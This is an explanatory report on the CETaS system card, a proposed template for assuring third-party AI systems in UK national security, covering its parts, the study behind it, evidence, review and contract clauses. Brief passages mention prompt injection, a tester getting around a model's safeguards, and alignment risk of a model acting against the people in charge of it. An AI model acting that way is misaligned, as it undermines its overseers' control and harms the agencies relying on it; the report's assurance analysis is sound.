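# The CETaS system card for assuring suppliers' AI in UK national security

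## The problem of suppliers' AI and the study behind the proposal

The CETaS system card is a proposed form for recording the evidence that an artificial intelligence (AI) system is fit for use in UK national security. Ideally, a security body, such as an intelligence agency, would fill it in with the system's supplier before the system goes into service. *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (Powell and Oswald, 2024) presents the form, with advice on what should count as evidence, who should review it and what contracts should require suppliers to disclose. The report is a research proposal, not government policy.

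The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) is a research centre within the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. It opened in June 2022 to inform security policy, and the government's deputy chief scientific adviser for national security praised it at the launch, according to techUK's *The Alan Turing Institute launches the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security* (2022). Rosamund Powell, a research associate there, had worked on AI ethics and public policy. Marion Oswald, a law professor at Northumbria University, had more than thirty years' experience as a lawyer, including national security work for central government, and chaired the data ethics committee of West Midlands Police.

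### Why security bodies buy AI, and what they lose sight of

Private companies build the most capable AI systems, and government is short of people who could build rivals to them. *AI Assurance for UK National Security* (Powell and Oswald, 2024), the policy brief that accompanied the report, calls industry's involvement "essential" if security bodies want to keep pace, and cites tight budgets as well as missing skills. The full report makes the slightly more guarded claim that suppliers are the only option "in some circumstances". Powell and Oswald ask how far an agency should prefer buying AI to building it, but at the end of their introduction they leave the question to further research.

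When an agency buys a tool for sorting foreign-language documents, the supplier may have adapted a model from a second company, which trained it on text that other firms collected and labelled. The tool may also run on rented computers abroad. The agency sees only the finished product, and did not choose the data, watch the training or decide which tests to run.

One government representative told Powell and Oswald that the "biggest issue" with suppliers' AI is the provenance of the data, meaning where it came from and who has handled it. The data may be biased, or an attacker may have planted misleading examples in it. A supplier worried about copyright also has a reason not to disclose its origins. Officials were also concerned about the provenance of the models, because they could not always tell who else was using the same one. Other customers face these problems too, but a security agency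 tolerates fewer errors than most and has to meet stricter legal and security requirements.

Military buyers have similar trouble. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, Di Cooke's 2026 brief for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, examines how the Ministry of Defence buys AI. The ministry's standard contract terms on intellectual property developed around patents, designs and technical documents, and do not fit training data or model weights (the learned numbers that determine what a model does). Cooke also warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into service as conditions drift away from those it was trained on. The brief does not cover the intelligence agencies, so it is not evidence of what they lack, though the technical causes it describes would apply to them too.

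Buyers may also lose control over whether the system keeps running. Powell and Oswald mention this only briefly, as a risk of unstable supplies of hardware and computing power. By 2026 it had become a public argument. Stan (2026) reported in *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off* that George Williamson, the head of the Alan Turing Institute, said the UK needs its own AI so that it does not depend on foreign systems that someone could cut off. The think tank IPPR points out in *Locked in* that the United States has already restricted access to the most advanced AI and has asked laboratories to hold back new models from the UK's AI Security Institute. A system card can record that a system depends on a foreign company, but it cannot ensure that the company keeps providing the service.

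### What the terms mean

Powell and Oswald define a third-party AI system as one designed, developed or deployed at least partly outside the organisation that will use it. This deliberately wide definition covers a system that an agency commissions from a defence contractor, a commercial product that thousands of other customers use, and a freely available model that the agency downloads without any contact with its makers. These cases differ in how many outsiders took part, how close the agency's relationship with them is, and how much of the work they controlled. An agency with no relationship to the maker has to gather all the evidence itself.

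The CETaS report defines AI assurance as the processes by which people evaluate and communicate, throughout a system's life, how far it meets three conditions: it does what it is supposed to do and nothing it should not; it complies with established ethical principles and the values of the organisation using it; and it is lawful and suits its particular setting. The shorter definition in the executive summary leaves out the law. Assurance produces an assurance case, a central document that sets out the evidence and argument that a system meets its requirements. The completed CETaS card is meant to be that document. Assurance in this sense does not remove risk or rank systems by score.

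Assurance of third-party AI means checking a system that came from outside the agency, which may do all of the checking itself. It is easily confused with third-party assurance, which means checking by an outside assessor, whoever built the system. British police forces used third-party assurance when they adopted live facial recognition. They had the National Physical Laboratory test it for accuracy and bias, and the laboratory passed the work to a private company, according to *Growing the UK’s AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026). Ministers want more firms to offer third-party assurance, according to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). Even the 2026 paper, which was written for CETaS, at one point describes the 2024 CETaS report as research on third-party assurance, although that report is mainly about the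 assurance of third-party AI.

### Three problems of governance

Powell and Oswald name three problems that keep security bodies from working out which outside systems to deploy.

The supplier knows how it built the system, but the customer often lacks staff who would know what to ask. One industry interviewee called "ignorance in the D&S sector" (defence and security) the biggest single obstacle to buying systems that work. A supplier has an interest in blaming the customer, but an academic made much the same complaint, and a government representative worried that review boards would lack the capacity to review every system. Suppliers also need specific guidance on what government requires. Without it, they cannot be sure which safeguards to build in or which results to pass on.

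An agency needs a supplier to disclose its methods and data, which the supplier may see as trade secrets. The supplier often has more bargaining power because few others can offer the same product. Powell and Oswald conclude that suppliers need stronger incentives to be open.

Responsibility for safeguards can also be unclear. Several organisations may each contribute a part without agreeing who should carry out which checks, so each can assume another has done them.

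These problems make one another worse. A customer that cannot judge evidence will not notice when a supplier leaves some out, and a supplier that doesn't expect its evidence to be read closely has little reason to supply more. A shared form can settle who provides which piece of evidence, but by itself it does little about skills or commercial motives, so Powell and Oswald pair it with contract clauses and training for reviewers.

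The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body, had already published a portfolio of assurance techniques, and the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, Dstl, had written a guide for defence. In the government's online catalogue of such techniques, the Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security* justifies a new approach by saying that no other was dedicated to national security. Powell and Oswald also heard complaints that existing work paid too little attention to deliberate attacks on AI systems, and that most tools were either technical or ethical when reviewers needed both together. They were told that there were too many standards, impact assessments and metrics for developers and officials to choose between, and that practitioners disliked academic frameworks written in terms practitioners could not use.

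Other interviewees worried about the burden, saying that procurement was already slow and that a demanding process would favour large companies over start-ups. These complaints are hard to resolve together, because a form that closes every gap in the evidence will be long, and a small firm may not have the staff to complete it.

### The 2023 study

Powell and Oswald based the proposal on research they did from June to September 2023. They reviewed academic and policy literature on AI supply chains, security, assurance and procurement. They also held semi-structured interviews with 28 people from government, industry and academia, using set topics but following up on the answers. Finally, they ran a workshop with 11 industry representatives with expertise in AI assurance for national security.

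This is a sensible design for finding out what practitioners miss. Much of the relevant experience belongs to people who cannot publish it, and anonymity let officials speak about their own organisations' weaknesses. When interviewees from different sides describe the same gap, as they did with skills, it is probably real.

The numbers are small, though, and Powell and Oswald do not break down the 28 by sector, so a reader cannot tell how widely any opinion was held. Many of the report's points rest on a single interview. The workshop drew only on industry, and its suggestions went straight into the card's requirements on performance and security. Suppliers therefore helped write the tests they would face. They may well know best which tests are practical, but they also have reason to prefer the ones they already run.

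The study also cannot show that the card leads to better decisions. Nobody had used it on a real system when the report came out. Powell and Oswald illustrate it with three hypothetical cases, and their main recommendation is that agencies and suppliers should trial it. Showing a benefit would require something like a comparison in which reviewers with the card catch faults that reviewers with ordinary documentation miss, and interviews cannot provide that evidence. Powell and Oswald also say that they do not cover particular technologies, such as large language models or biometrics, in depth, that they do not work through the specific statutes that govern the agencies, and that the technical side, especially security, needs more development.

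### Three ways to document an AI system

Before designing their own form, Powell and Oswald compared three existing kinds of document.

A model card is a short, standardised description of one AI model that covers its purpose, data, performance and limits. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2018, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable AI models, publishes a widely used template. GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, already stored model cards in its own software, Bailo. The format is useful mainly because every card has the same headings, so readers can easily compare two models. Developers also know the format and can fill in a card quickly.

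The main weakness of the usual model card is that it does not separate claims from the evidence for them. A government representative complained that people can "just write down an opinion on the model card". A supplier that wants to make a sale will tend to describe the product's virtues. A model card also covers only the model, but many safeguards are elsewhere, such as in the user interface. One product may also chain several models together.

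A supplier's system card has a wider scope, covering the models and other components that make up the finished product. Meta published one in 2022 for Instagram's feed. Powell and Oswald's main example is OpenAI's March 2023 card for GPT-4, then its newest language model. It describes the company's safety work on the model and the surrounding system, including consultations with experts and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Large companies were clearly willing to write such documents, which counted in the format's favour.

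But the GPT-4 card is long and has no fixed format, and OpenAI decided what went into it. An industry interviewee said that such a card makes it easy to be convinced by the evidence that is there and hard to see what is missing, especially for a reader without technical training. I think this is the most telling point in the comparison, because a standard form would show missing information as an empty box. Powell and Oswald also found that the GPT-4 card paid little attention to legal compliance, which a security body cannot leave out.

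Argument-based assurance comes from engineering, where makers of safety-critical equipment use it to justify their designs. The developer splits a broad goal into narrower claims and attaches evidence to each, usually in a flowchart. If the goal is that analysts can explain a tool's results, one claim might be that the tool displays the passages behind each result, which a technical test could support. Another might be that analysts understand the display, which could be supported by a trial with analysts.

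The method pushes suppliers to support their claims and shows reviewers how each piece of evidence bears on each claim. But a case is slow to write and hard to read, and agencies were already short of people who could review one. Each case also has its own structure, which makes two systems hard to compare. Ready-made patterns for common goals would save some of the work. Powell already knew the method, having co-written a 2022 report that applied it to digital mental healthcare, but she and Oswald did not choose it as the main format.

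Powell and Oswald chose a structured system card. It covers the whole system, as a supplier's system card does, and has fixed headings like a model card. Its six parts run from a summary and the legal basis to plans for later review. It takes its demand for evidence from argument-based assurance, and the template has a column for evidence beside each instruction. They wanted a document that non-experts could read and reviewers could check for gaps, with some room to adapt it to new technologies. They also wanted it to be close enough to industry practice that companies would agree to use it.

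The reasoning is persuasive, but it comes from interviews and literature, and nobody completed all three kinds of document for the same system to see which served reviewers best. Powell and Oswald define an assurance case as evidence arranged in a logical argument. A drawback of the compromise is that a completed template can hold plenty of evidence without such an argument. Only the part on ethics includes an explicit instruction to make clear how the evidence supports the stated goal. In the other parts, reviewers may have to work out that connection themselves.

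## What the system card asks for, part by part

Powell and Oswald think suppliers can usefully contribute to three of the template's six parts. Judging by the instructions, these are the parts on the supply chain, on performance and security, and on ethics. The security body writes the other three, but it will need some facts from the supplier for those too, such as the dates of upcoming updates.

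### The summary

Part one is for senior officials with little time. One told Powell and Oswald that these readers need "headline points" and the assurance that trusted experts have looked closely at the rest. The security body gives the system's name, version and components in a sentence or two, and says which of its goals the system serves. It also says how "load bearing" the system is, meaning roughly how much of the organisation's work depends on it. Finally, it lists the organisations that built the system, at least one contact at each, the licence, and the dates of the next update and review.

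The body also names who will fill in the card and who will assess it, and it must keep the two roles separate. Otherwise, an official who had spent a year on a purchase could end up assessing their own evidence.

Officials may mark the main findings red, amber or green. The template does not define the colours, so two teams could rate the same weakness differently. A hurried reader may look at little besides the colours.

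### Mission and law

The security body completes part two alone. It sets out who will use the system, how often and for what, and which uses it forbids. It must flag any planned use that the maker did not design the product for. It describes how the system will fit in with existing decisions and technology and, where relevant, how the system will affect employees' working conditions. It must also explain why the system is better than options without an algorithm, including the way staff do the job now. A team buying a translation tool, for instance, would have to compare it with hiring more linguists.

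The legal entry covers the statutory function the system serves and any limits on collecting or analysing data, including those in the Investigatory Powers Act and in individual warrants. It also covers necessity and proportionality, the human rights test of whether an intrusion is needed and is no greater than its purpose justifies. Lawyers must say whether anyone will need to use the output in court. The part ends with the licence or other purchase arrangement, links to the contracts, and any assurances the body requested from bidders.

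A supplier could hardly write part two, since it may not know what the agency's warrants permit. But the agency needs the supplier's evidence to finish it, because proportionality depends on what data the system takes in and how many people's messages it shows an analyst. Those facts belong in later parts of the card, so the lawyers would have to return to part two once the technical staff had finished.

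Existing model cards often combine legal and ethical matters. Powell and Oswald separate them because they want ethical checks to build on legal compliance. An academic told them, "Just because it is legal, doesn't mean it is moral." With one combined heading, a team might treat a lawyer's approval as settling the ethics, or let an impressive fairness assessment distract from a doubtful legal basis. Care also matters because a later inquiry might use the completed card as evidence of whether the agency kept to its warrants. The two categories still overlap, since privacy is one of the ethical headings and also a large part of a proportionality assessment.

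### The supply chain

For part three, the agency and supplier list the stages of the system's life, from design to deployment, and say whether government or industry led each one. They attribute each stage to an organisation, or to a department if the organisation has more than 100 people, and give a contact there. They also identify any contributors with security clearance, because an agency can discuss a sensitive use freely only with them.

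Next comes provenance, under five headings:

- **Data:** what the developers trained the system on, where they got it and how they have updated it, with links to the full datasets and to any audits where possible.
- **Hardware:** what equipment the system uses and how the supplier obtained it.
- **Compute:** where the computing power comes from, and how the supplier will meet continuing needs.
- **Models:** every model in the system, including earlier versions.
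- **System:** how the developers combined these components, and anything else they added.

A supplier may know the answers for its own work but very little about a firm two steps further back in the supply chain. It may also refuse to share what it knows, a limitation that Powell and Oswald acknowledge in their entry in the government's catalogue. If the contract does not require disclosure, the agency fills in what it can and decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

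The last entry is a risk assessment, which gives the agency a second source of evidence when the supplier's answers provide little information. It might include a report from a site visit to the supplier, or a questionnaire on whether the supplier collected its data lawfully and ethically. The agency can also check the supplier against a published framework for supply chain security, or investigate whether its other customers are a security concern. Site visits are slow, but they are one of the few items here that don't rely on what the supplier says.

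### Performance and security

Part four begins with test results. Suppliers must give precision and recall at different thresholds, say which thresholds they used and explain why they chose each metric.

Suppose, for example, that a supplier's tool screens 10,000 messages, of which 100 are important to the agency. It scores each message and flags those above a threshold that the agency can adjust. Recall is the share of the important messages that the tool flags, and precision is the share of flagged messages that are important. Accuracy is the share of all 10,000 messages that the tool sorts correctly.

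| Setting | Messages flagged | Important ones caught | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 300 | 90 | 90% | 30% | 97.8% |
| High threshold | 100 | 70 | 70% | 70% | 99.4% |
| Flag nothing | 0 | 0 | 0% | undefined | 99% |

At the low threshold the tool makes 220 mistakes, made up of 210 false alarms and 10 missed messages. A tool that flags nothing makes only 100 mistakes, so it scores higher on accuracy even though it is useless. A supplier that reported only accuracy could hide this.

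Neither threshold is right for every purpose. Moving from the high one to the low one finds another 20 important messages, but analysts have to read another 200 messages to get them. If a missed message could mean a missed attack, that is probably worth it. If the agency only has enough analysts to read 100 messages, it can't use the low threshold. The choice also matters legally, because analysts open 210 irrelevant messages at the low threshold and 30 at the high one. People often avoid the choice by reporting the F1 score, a single figure that combines precision and recall. Here F1 is 45% at the low threshold and 70% at the high one, so choosing by F1 would mean using the high threshold whatever the mission. This is why the system card asks for a reason beside each metric.

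The supplier's own test data can mislead as well. Suppose the supplier tested the low threshold on 10,000 messages, half of them important, and the tool caught important messages and raised false alarms at the same rates as before. It would catch 4,500 important messages and wrongly flag about 106 others, for a precision of roughly 98%. On the agency's real traffic, its precision is 30%. This gap comes only from important messages being rarer in the real traffic, and doesn't account for any difference in their content. Powell and Oswald say that security bodies will usually need to run their own tests, since a supplier cannot fully reproduce the setting where they will use the system.

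Suppliers must also break results down by group and justify their choice of groups. Powell and Oswald suggest gender and ethnicity, but for this tool language might matter more. If 20 of the 100 important messages were in a rare language and the tool caught only 12 of them, it could still catch 90 of the 100 overall by catching 78 of the other 80.

The remaining performance items are how the system performs on inputs unlike its training data, how often incidents occur in live use and, where relevant, how likely errors are. For a new product, the supplier has no live incidents to report. The template sets no pass marks, so the agency has to decide what level of error it can accept.

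The security half is looser and asks for "all available evidence" that people considered AI security throughout the project. This evidence could be compliance with international standards or National Cyber Security Centre guidance, red-teaming reports, or data storage plans. Where possible, the supplier should also state any remaining risks. A government representative hoped that most companies were good at other kinds of testing and said that "what they might be missing is this security stuff".

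Evidence that attacks fail is stronger than evidence that a supplier considered them. A company can be certified for following a sound process even if its product is easy to fool. Red teaming comes closer to the evidence a reviewer needs, provided the report includes what the attackers tried and how long they had. Many of the relevant standards were still drafts when Powell and Oswald wrote, and one interviewee thought the field needed "way, way more research".

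### Ethics

Part five needs a set of agreed principles, and the national security community did not have one. The Ministry of Defence had its own, as did wider government AI policy. Powell and Oswald therefore borrowed four headings from GCHQ: fairness, transparency and accountability, empowerment, and privacy. They intend these as a stopgap until security bodies agree on a common list with precise definitions. They want that list to address the real effects of AI systems, be usable by the teams doing the work, and support principles already in law.

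GCHQ presented its four headings as challenges, so they identify areas of difficulty but don't specify what a system must achieve. A supplier could write several pages on empowerment, which the template does not define, and a reviewer would have no basis for calling them inadequate. Fairness is more clearly specified because GCHQ divided it into fairness of data, design and outcome. If the screening tool had too few training examples in the rare language, that would be a problem of data, and the messages it missed in that language would be a problem of outcome.

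The supplier and agency explain how the project team dealt with each challenge, often giving several pieces of evidence under one heading. Until the companion guidance exists, the template refers them to the UK government's and the OECD's general catalogues of methods. These include audits and impact assessments, but the methods weren't chosen with intelligence work in mind.

### Monitoring and review

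Part six covers what happens after approval. The security body shows that its staff have the skills to use the system, or that it has a plan to train them. It describes how it will monitor the system's effects, how users can report errors, and how those reports will influence decisions to update or retire the system. For riskier uses, it may attach a plan for dealing with harms it has foreseen.

The system card also sets dates for review. It needs revising with every supplier update or retraining. Sometimes it needs revising even when the software has not changed, for example when staff start using the system for a new purpose or when the agency's permission to keep certain data is about to expire. If a new use makes much of the old evidence irrelevant, the agency may have to start a new card. Powell and Oswald leave systems that learn continuously for later trials, since such a system could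 change between any two reviews.

### General-purpose models and agents

The performance instructions suit a classifier, which sorts things into categories, much better than a chatbot or an agent (a system that carries out a task in many steps, using other software). A model that drafts an intelligence summary has no classification threshold to adjust. Reviewers would want to know how often it invents a fact or omits an important one, though experts may disagree about which facts are important. For an agent, they would also want to know how many tasks it completes and what it damages or discloses when it goes wrong.

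The template allows for this to some extent, because it asks first for metrics that suit the context. An agency could enter a rate of invented facts there without changing the form, but it would get little help in choosing a metric. It would also still have to report precision and recall or explain their absence. Those two measures would remain useful for parts of a larger system, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests. The item on unfamiliar inputs is harder to adapt, because a tester cannot be sure which inputs are unfamiliar to a model if the company does not disclose what it trained the model on.

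Claude Fable 5.2, which the American company Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, shows why the system details in part one would have to specify which product an agency was using. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on one model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Testing the safeguards on one product would therefore provide little evidence about those on the other.

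The supplier's accompanying system card has chapters on training, dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, safeguards and agent safety, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's commentary that follows the card's section numbers. Much of this could go into part four. The section on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the AI will read, would matter to any agency that wanted an AI agent to work through foreign documents. An assessment by METR would give reviewers an outside evaluator's view of the model's capabilities.

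The provenance entries would be harder to fill. Anthropic did not disclose the training data, architecture or training methods of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when it launched them in June, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Mowshowitz calls the training section of the 5.2 card "the usual" summary, which gives no sign of fuller disclosure. Without it, the data entry would hold a general description, whereas Powell and Oswald want links to datasets.

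The company would be unable to fill in other entries, however open it was. A public card cannot include an agency's legal basis, results on the agency's secret material or whether its analysts have had training. Even in part four, the supplier's results cover the model, while the agency's finished system might add a search tool, a database and the agency's own instructions.

The supplier's card also covers alignment risk, the danger that a model will act against the intentions of the people in charge of it. Powell and Oswald's definition of assurance includes a system doing nothing it shouldn't, but no field in their CETaS template directly addresses this risk. The omission hardly matters for software that only sorts messages, but it does matter for an agent with access to an agency's files.

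New versions arrive quickly too. Fable 5 came out in June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 is dated 1 September, and 5.2 followed ten weeks later. An agency that followed part six and moved to each new version would have revised its card twice in five months. Suppliers also revise their documents between versions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared on 3 September, and six days later the company added a warning that an absence of observed failures did not establish reliability across settings. An agency that had copied the evidence on the first day would not have that warning, which a reviewer would want. The template ties revisions to changes in the system and its use, but does not mention changes in the supplier's evidence.

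### When a supplier has to withdraw a model

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's launch, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Officials said a tester had found a serious way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said the flaw was narrow and exposed only minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

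The department lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 returned the next day, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). Mitchell's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* (2026) reports that some American organisations had regained Mythos 5 earlier under a separate approval. A British agency that depended on Fable 5 would have lost it for almost three weeks without warning.

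Switching to another American supplier might not have solved the problem. The US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that allied users can lose access to a frontier model overnight if the US government wishes.

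The supply chain part covers this only indirectly. Provenance concerns where something came from, and the model entry covers earlier versions but not whether the current one will remain available. The compute entry covers future needs, but only for computing power. Anthropic could have completed both entries fully on 11 June and still had to withdraw the model the next day. The risk assessment comes closer. Under one framework it suggests, the Australian government's principles for critical technology supply chains, organisations should consider foreign governments' influence on suppliers. That could prompt a careful official to note the danger, but the template has no question about what the agency would do if it lost the model.

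Some of the necessary information goes in other parts of the card. The "load bearing" entry in part one would show how much harm a withdrawal could do, and part two describes how staff did the work before. But the purpose of that description is to justify the purchase. Nothing requires the agency to keep the old method working, and after two years the people who knew it may have left.

A field on continuity of access would fill the gap. It could record where the model runs, which governments can order the supplier to stop, what the agency would use instead and when the agency last tested that replacement. A model already on the agency's own computers would keep running if the supplier closed its online service. But the agency might be unable to obtain the next version, since Rozenshtein considers model weights the clearest fit for export controls.

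Some answers would be guesswork. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that it is still unsettled whether using a model from abroad counts as an export. In October the US government still had not published its framework for advanced models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists, among other unknowns, whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

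## How the evidence is produced, reviewed and secured by contract

A supplier can fill in the whole card with confident descriptions, and the agency can still learn nothing from it. Powell and Oswald therefore want the template backed by guidance on what counts as good evidence, people who can judge it, and contracts that require suppliers to provide it. They outline the guidance and the contract clauses but leave others to write them.

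### Choosing what counts as evidence

Powell and Oswald start from a government list of eight techniques and add red teaming and international standards. Performance testing, for example, measures a system against set targets, and a bias audit looks for unfair patterns in its data or results. A compliance audit checks whether the company follows its own rules and the law. Each technique comes in many competing versions. Agencies also need techniques that few other customers would use, such as a structured way to assess whether an intrusion is proportionate.

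One option is to put every system through the same tests. Reviewers could then compare two products directly, and experts could check more carefully that each test measures what it should, because they would have only a few to maintain. This works best for technical performance. There is no agreed score for whether analysts understand a tool's results, and many interviewees thought people already relied too much on technical tests. A single score can also hide a failure, as the screening tool's overall recall hid its weakness in a rare language.

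The alternative is a portfolio of techniques from which the agency chooses to suit each use. The agency can demand more evidence where the stakes are higher and drop outdated methods. This suits bought systems because suppliers already have their own methods. Palantir, an American data analysis company, has a framework for responsible development, and Microsoft has a fairness checklist. An agency that accepted evidence only in its own format would have to reject sound evidence. The agency's influence over the system also varies. If it helps with the design, it can insist on a security standard from the start. If it controls only deployment, it may have to rely on attacking the finished product to find weaknesses.

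Suppliers who can choose freely will tend to pick techniques their products pass. Powell and Oswald's proposed compromise would limit this with a small, searchable repository of techniques approved for national security. The repository would include advice on choosing between techniques and completed example cases for particular technologies, such as language models in intelligence analysis. The advice matters most here, because an approved audit can still be the wrong one. For instance, an audit of the screening tool's training data might not reveal the messages the tool misses in live use.

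Powell and Oswald cite the US Department of Defense's interactive toolkit, released in November 2023, as a model for the guidance. In *AI and Defence*, Whittaker describes a similar British resource, a 2026 handbook from the Ministry of Defence's Defence AI Centre that sets out what evidence suppliers should gather and where they should refer problems. Its content on law, ethics and governance was unfinished when he wrote. The CETaS card also needs guidance most in these areas, because its ethics headings are so loosely defined.

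The guidance could help or hurt start-ups. A short list saves a small firm from searching through hundreds of methods, and a worked example shows how much evidence is enough. But if the list emphasises certificates and outside audits, a firm with ten employees may have to pay about as much as one with ten thousand. Powell and Oswald would let agencies ask for less evidence in low-stakes uses, but that would do little for a start-up whose only product is for high-stakes uses. The ministry's ten largest suppliers already receive 39% of its procurement budget, according to Di Cooke's brief for the Washington think tank CSIS.

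### Evidence without an argument

Powell and Oswald's definition of an assurance case requires a logical argument, but the template has no instruction to provide one, and its two columns, for instructions and evidence, leave nowhere to set it out. The description of the same document in their executive summary, "compiled evidence", is therefore more accurate.

Suppose the supplier of the screening tool enters a recall of 90% at the low threshold. The agency wants to conclude that its analysts will see most of the important messages in time to act. That follows only if the test messages resembled the agency's real traffic, the agency uses the same threshold, and analysts read every flagged message. The supplier knows which threshold it tested but not how many analysts the agency has. The template includes a question about why the supplier chose recall as a measure, but the answer does not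 explain why 90% is good enough.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) addresses a similar weakness in AI companies' safety work, which often leaves the argument implicit. It starts from the ways a system could cause harm, derives test tasks to represent each one, specifies the test conditions, and links the results to a claim about safety. A critic can then challenge a particular link, for example by arguing that a test task is much easier than the harmful act it represents.

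Without a third column for the argument, reviewers have to construct it themselves. They are then judging a case they have partly written, which weakens the separation between the people who fill in the card and those who assess it. Powell and Oswald had practical reasons not to demand a full argument for every claim, and they say an assurance case can take different forms, but completing the column only for the few claims on which approval depends would add little work.

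### Who reviews the card, and against what standard

Powell and Oswald doubt that one person, or one profession, could assess a whole card, because the issues include copyright, data protection, liability, discrimination and the rights of the workers who helped to build the system. One interviewee suggested that a board of specialists from different fields advise a senior responsible officer. Another thought that people close to the system's use were best placed to make many of the judgements. They would understand the mission, but they may also want the tool more than anyone else does.

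Reviewers also cannot assess a whole system by adding up the evidence for each component, because each supplier's own tests would not show how well the components work together. Suppose a translation model preserves the meaning of 90% of foreign messages, and a screening tool catches 90% of the important ones when the text is clear. Together they might catch only 81% of the important messages, or fewer if the translation model is less accurate on the slang that those messages tend to contain.

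Someone still has to approve the system, and officials may be reluctant to take responsibility for something that no one person fully understands. Powell and Oswald propose treating AI like any other institutional risk, for which senior managers are accountable. A senior manager can then accept the remaining risk on the specialists' advice and reassess it when errors are found.

This process can produce false confidence. Powell and Oswald warn that assurance "can easily become a rubber-stamping exercise", and report that some security officials avoid the word for that reason. Skilled reviewers and a plain statement of the remaining risk would help, but a busy official may trust a thick, orderly file whatever it contains. Agencies could check for this by counting how often reviewers send a card back. Reviewers who never do so may not be reading closely.

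The reviewers also need to know how much risk is acceptable, which the report does not settle. Powell and Oswald say that the limits will vary with the potential harm and the urgency, and ask whether a supplier's refusal to reveal the source of its training data should be a red flag. Rejecting models on that basis would rule out some, such as Fable 5, but accepting them would leave the problem of provenance unresolved. For defence, the CSIS brief recommends publishing the minimum assurance required at each of the five risk levels in JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's AI directive, which would at least give suppliers a standard to aim for.

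One interviewee mentioned a safety engineering test that requires an organisation to make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable". In British safety law, this means reducing the risk until doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In an earlier CETaS report, Mariarosaria Taddeo and colleagues recommended the test for unpredictable AI, with a greater duty of care in higher-stakes decisions. Powell and Oswald think it may be too simple for national security, where the law also requires necessity and proportionality.

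They are probably right, because the tests have different criteria. The screening tool's supplier might pass the safety test by showing that no affordable change would reduce its false alarms. A lawyer could still conclude that reading so many innocent people's messages was disproportionate to the purpose.

There was less agreement on whether outsiders should take part. Interviewees generally did not regard independent oversight bodies as integral to assurance, although commissioners and other regulators might need to see the results. But the report warns that internal assessment could mean "marking your own homework favourably", and Powell and Oswald refer in their catalogue entry to "the importance of independent oversight over procurement decisions". The report suggests seconding industry staff as one check. They would add scarce skills, but some might be assessing a past or future employer.

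Private assessors could also do this work. The UK government sees a particular role for them in verifying systems independently, and CSIS proposes that the ministry hire them under contracts separate from the one for the system itself. That would prevent the supplier from choosing its own assessor. For intelligence work, the firms would also need security-cleared staff.

Many interviewees liked the idea of involving the public but were unsure how to do it when the operations are secret. One suggestion was to have people affected by such tools discuss an invented scenario, then use their conclusions to shape policy. This could inform the limits on acceptable risk, though not the approval of a particular system.

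### What contracts can secure

A law enforcement lawyer told Powell and Oswald that "contract is king". They suggest clauses that would let the agency or an independent firm audit the supplier and make spot checks. The supplier would have to document where its data came from, and report and fix faults. When harm occurred, it would also have to preserve a dated copy of the system, as happens with self-driving vehicles, so that investigators could examine the version involved. Other clauses would require the supplier to disclose customers who might be a security concern, and limit its use of the agency's data to improve its products.

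Suppliers may object that audits expose trade secrets. Powell and Oswald suggest escrow, in which a trusted third party holds the material for auditors to inspect. A supplier could instead give a warranty, such as a binding promise that it collected its data lawfully. A warranty reveals less, but it mainly gives the agency a legal claim after something has gone wrong. Powell and Oswald accept that incomplete knowledge may not be good enough in national security.

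The CETaS paper cites the City of Amsterdam's standard clauses as an example. The lawyer Jeroen Naves explained at a European Commission (2021) webinar that the clauses distinguish between kinds of transparency. Procedural transparency covers the system's purpose, the assumptions behind it, the categories of data and the risks its developers found. Technical transparency covers the source code, the data itself and the system's performance. Explainability means being able to say which factors produced a particular result and what change to the input would have altered it.

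According to *Public procurement conditions for trustworthy AI and algorithmic systems*, Amsterdam demands technical transparency only during an audit or when it needs the information to explain a decision, unless the software is open source. This is a sensible way to protect trade secrets, but an agency could not copy it unchanged, because performance counts as technical information and the agency might therefore have no routine right to the test results that part four of the card requires.

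Powell and Oswald's other example is the European Union's model clauses, though it is not an independent one. CIDOB's *AI Contract clauses for the Procurement of European Public Authorities* notes that they build on Amsterdam's. Under the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), a public body may audit its supplier once a year and after any substantial change to the system. It can appoint an independent auditor, interview the supplier's staff and visit its premises. A supplier that misses the public body's deadline for fixing a defect is in default.

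The buyer pays the auditor. It also pays the supplier a reasonable fee for its costs, unless the audit shows that the supplier broke its obligations. This is a practical answer to the worry about start-ups, at least for audits. The supplier must keep the system's automatic logs throughout the contract, but logs only record events, so investigators would still need a saved version of the system to reproduce a fault. The document is not the Commission's official position, and British lawyers would have to adapt it to the law of England and Wales.

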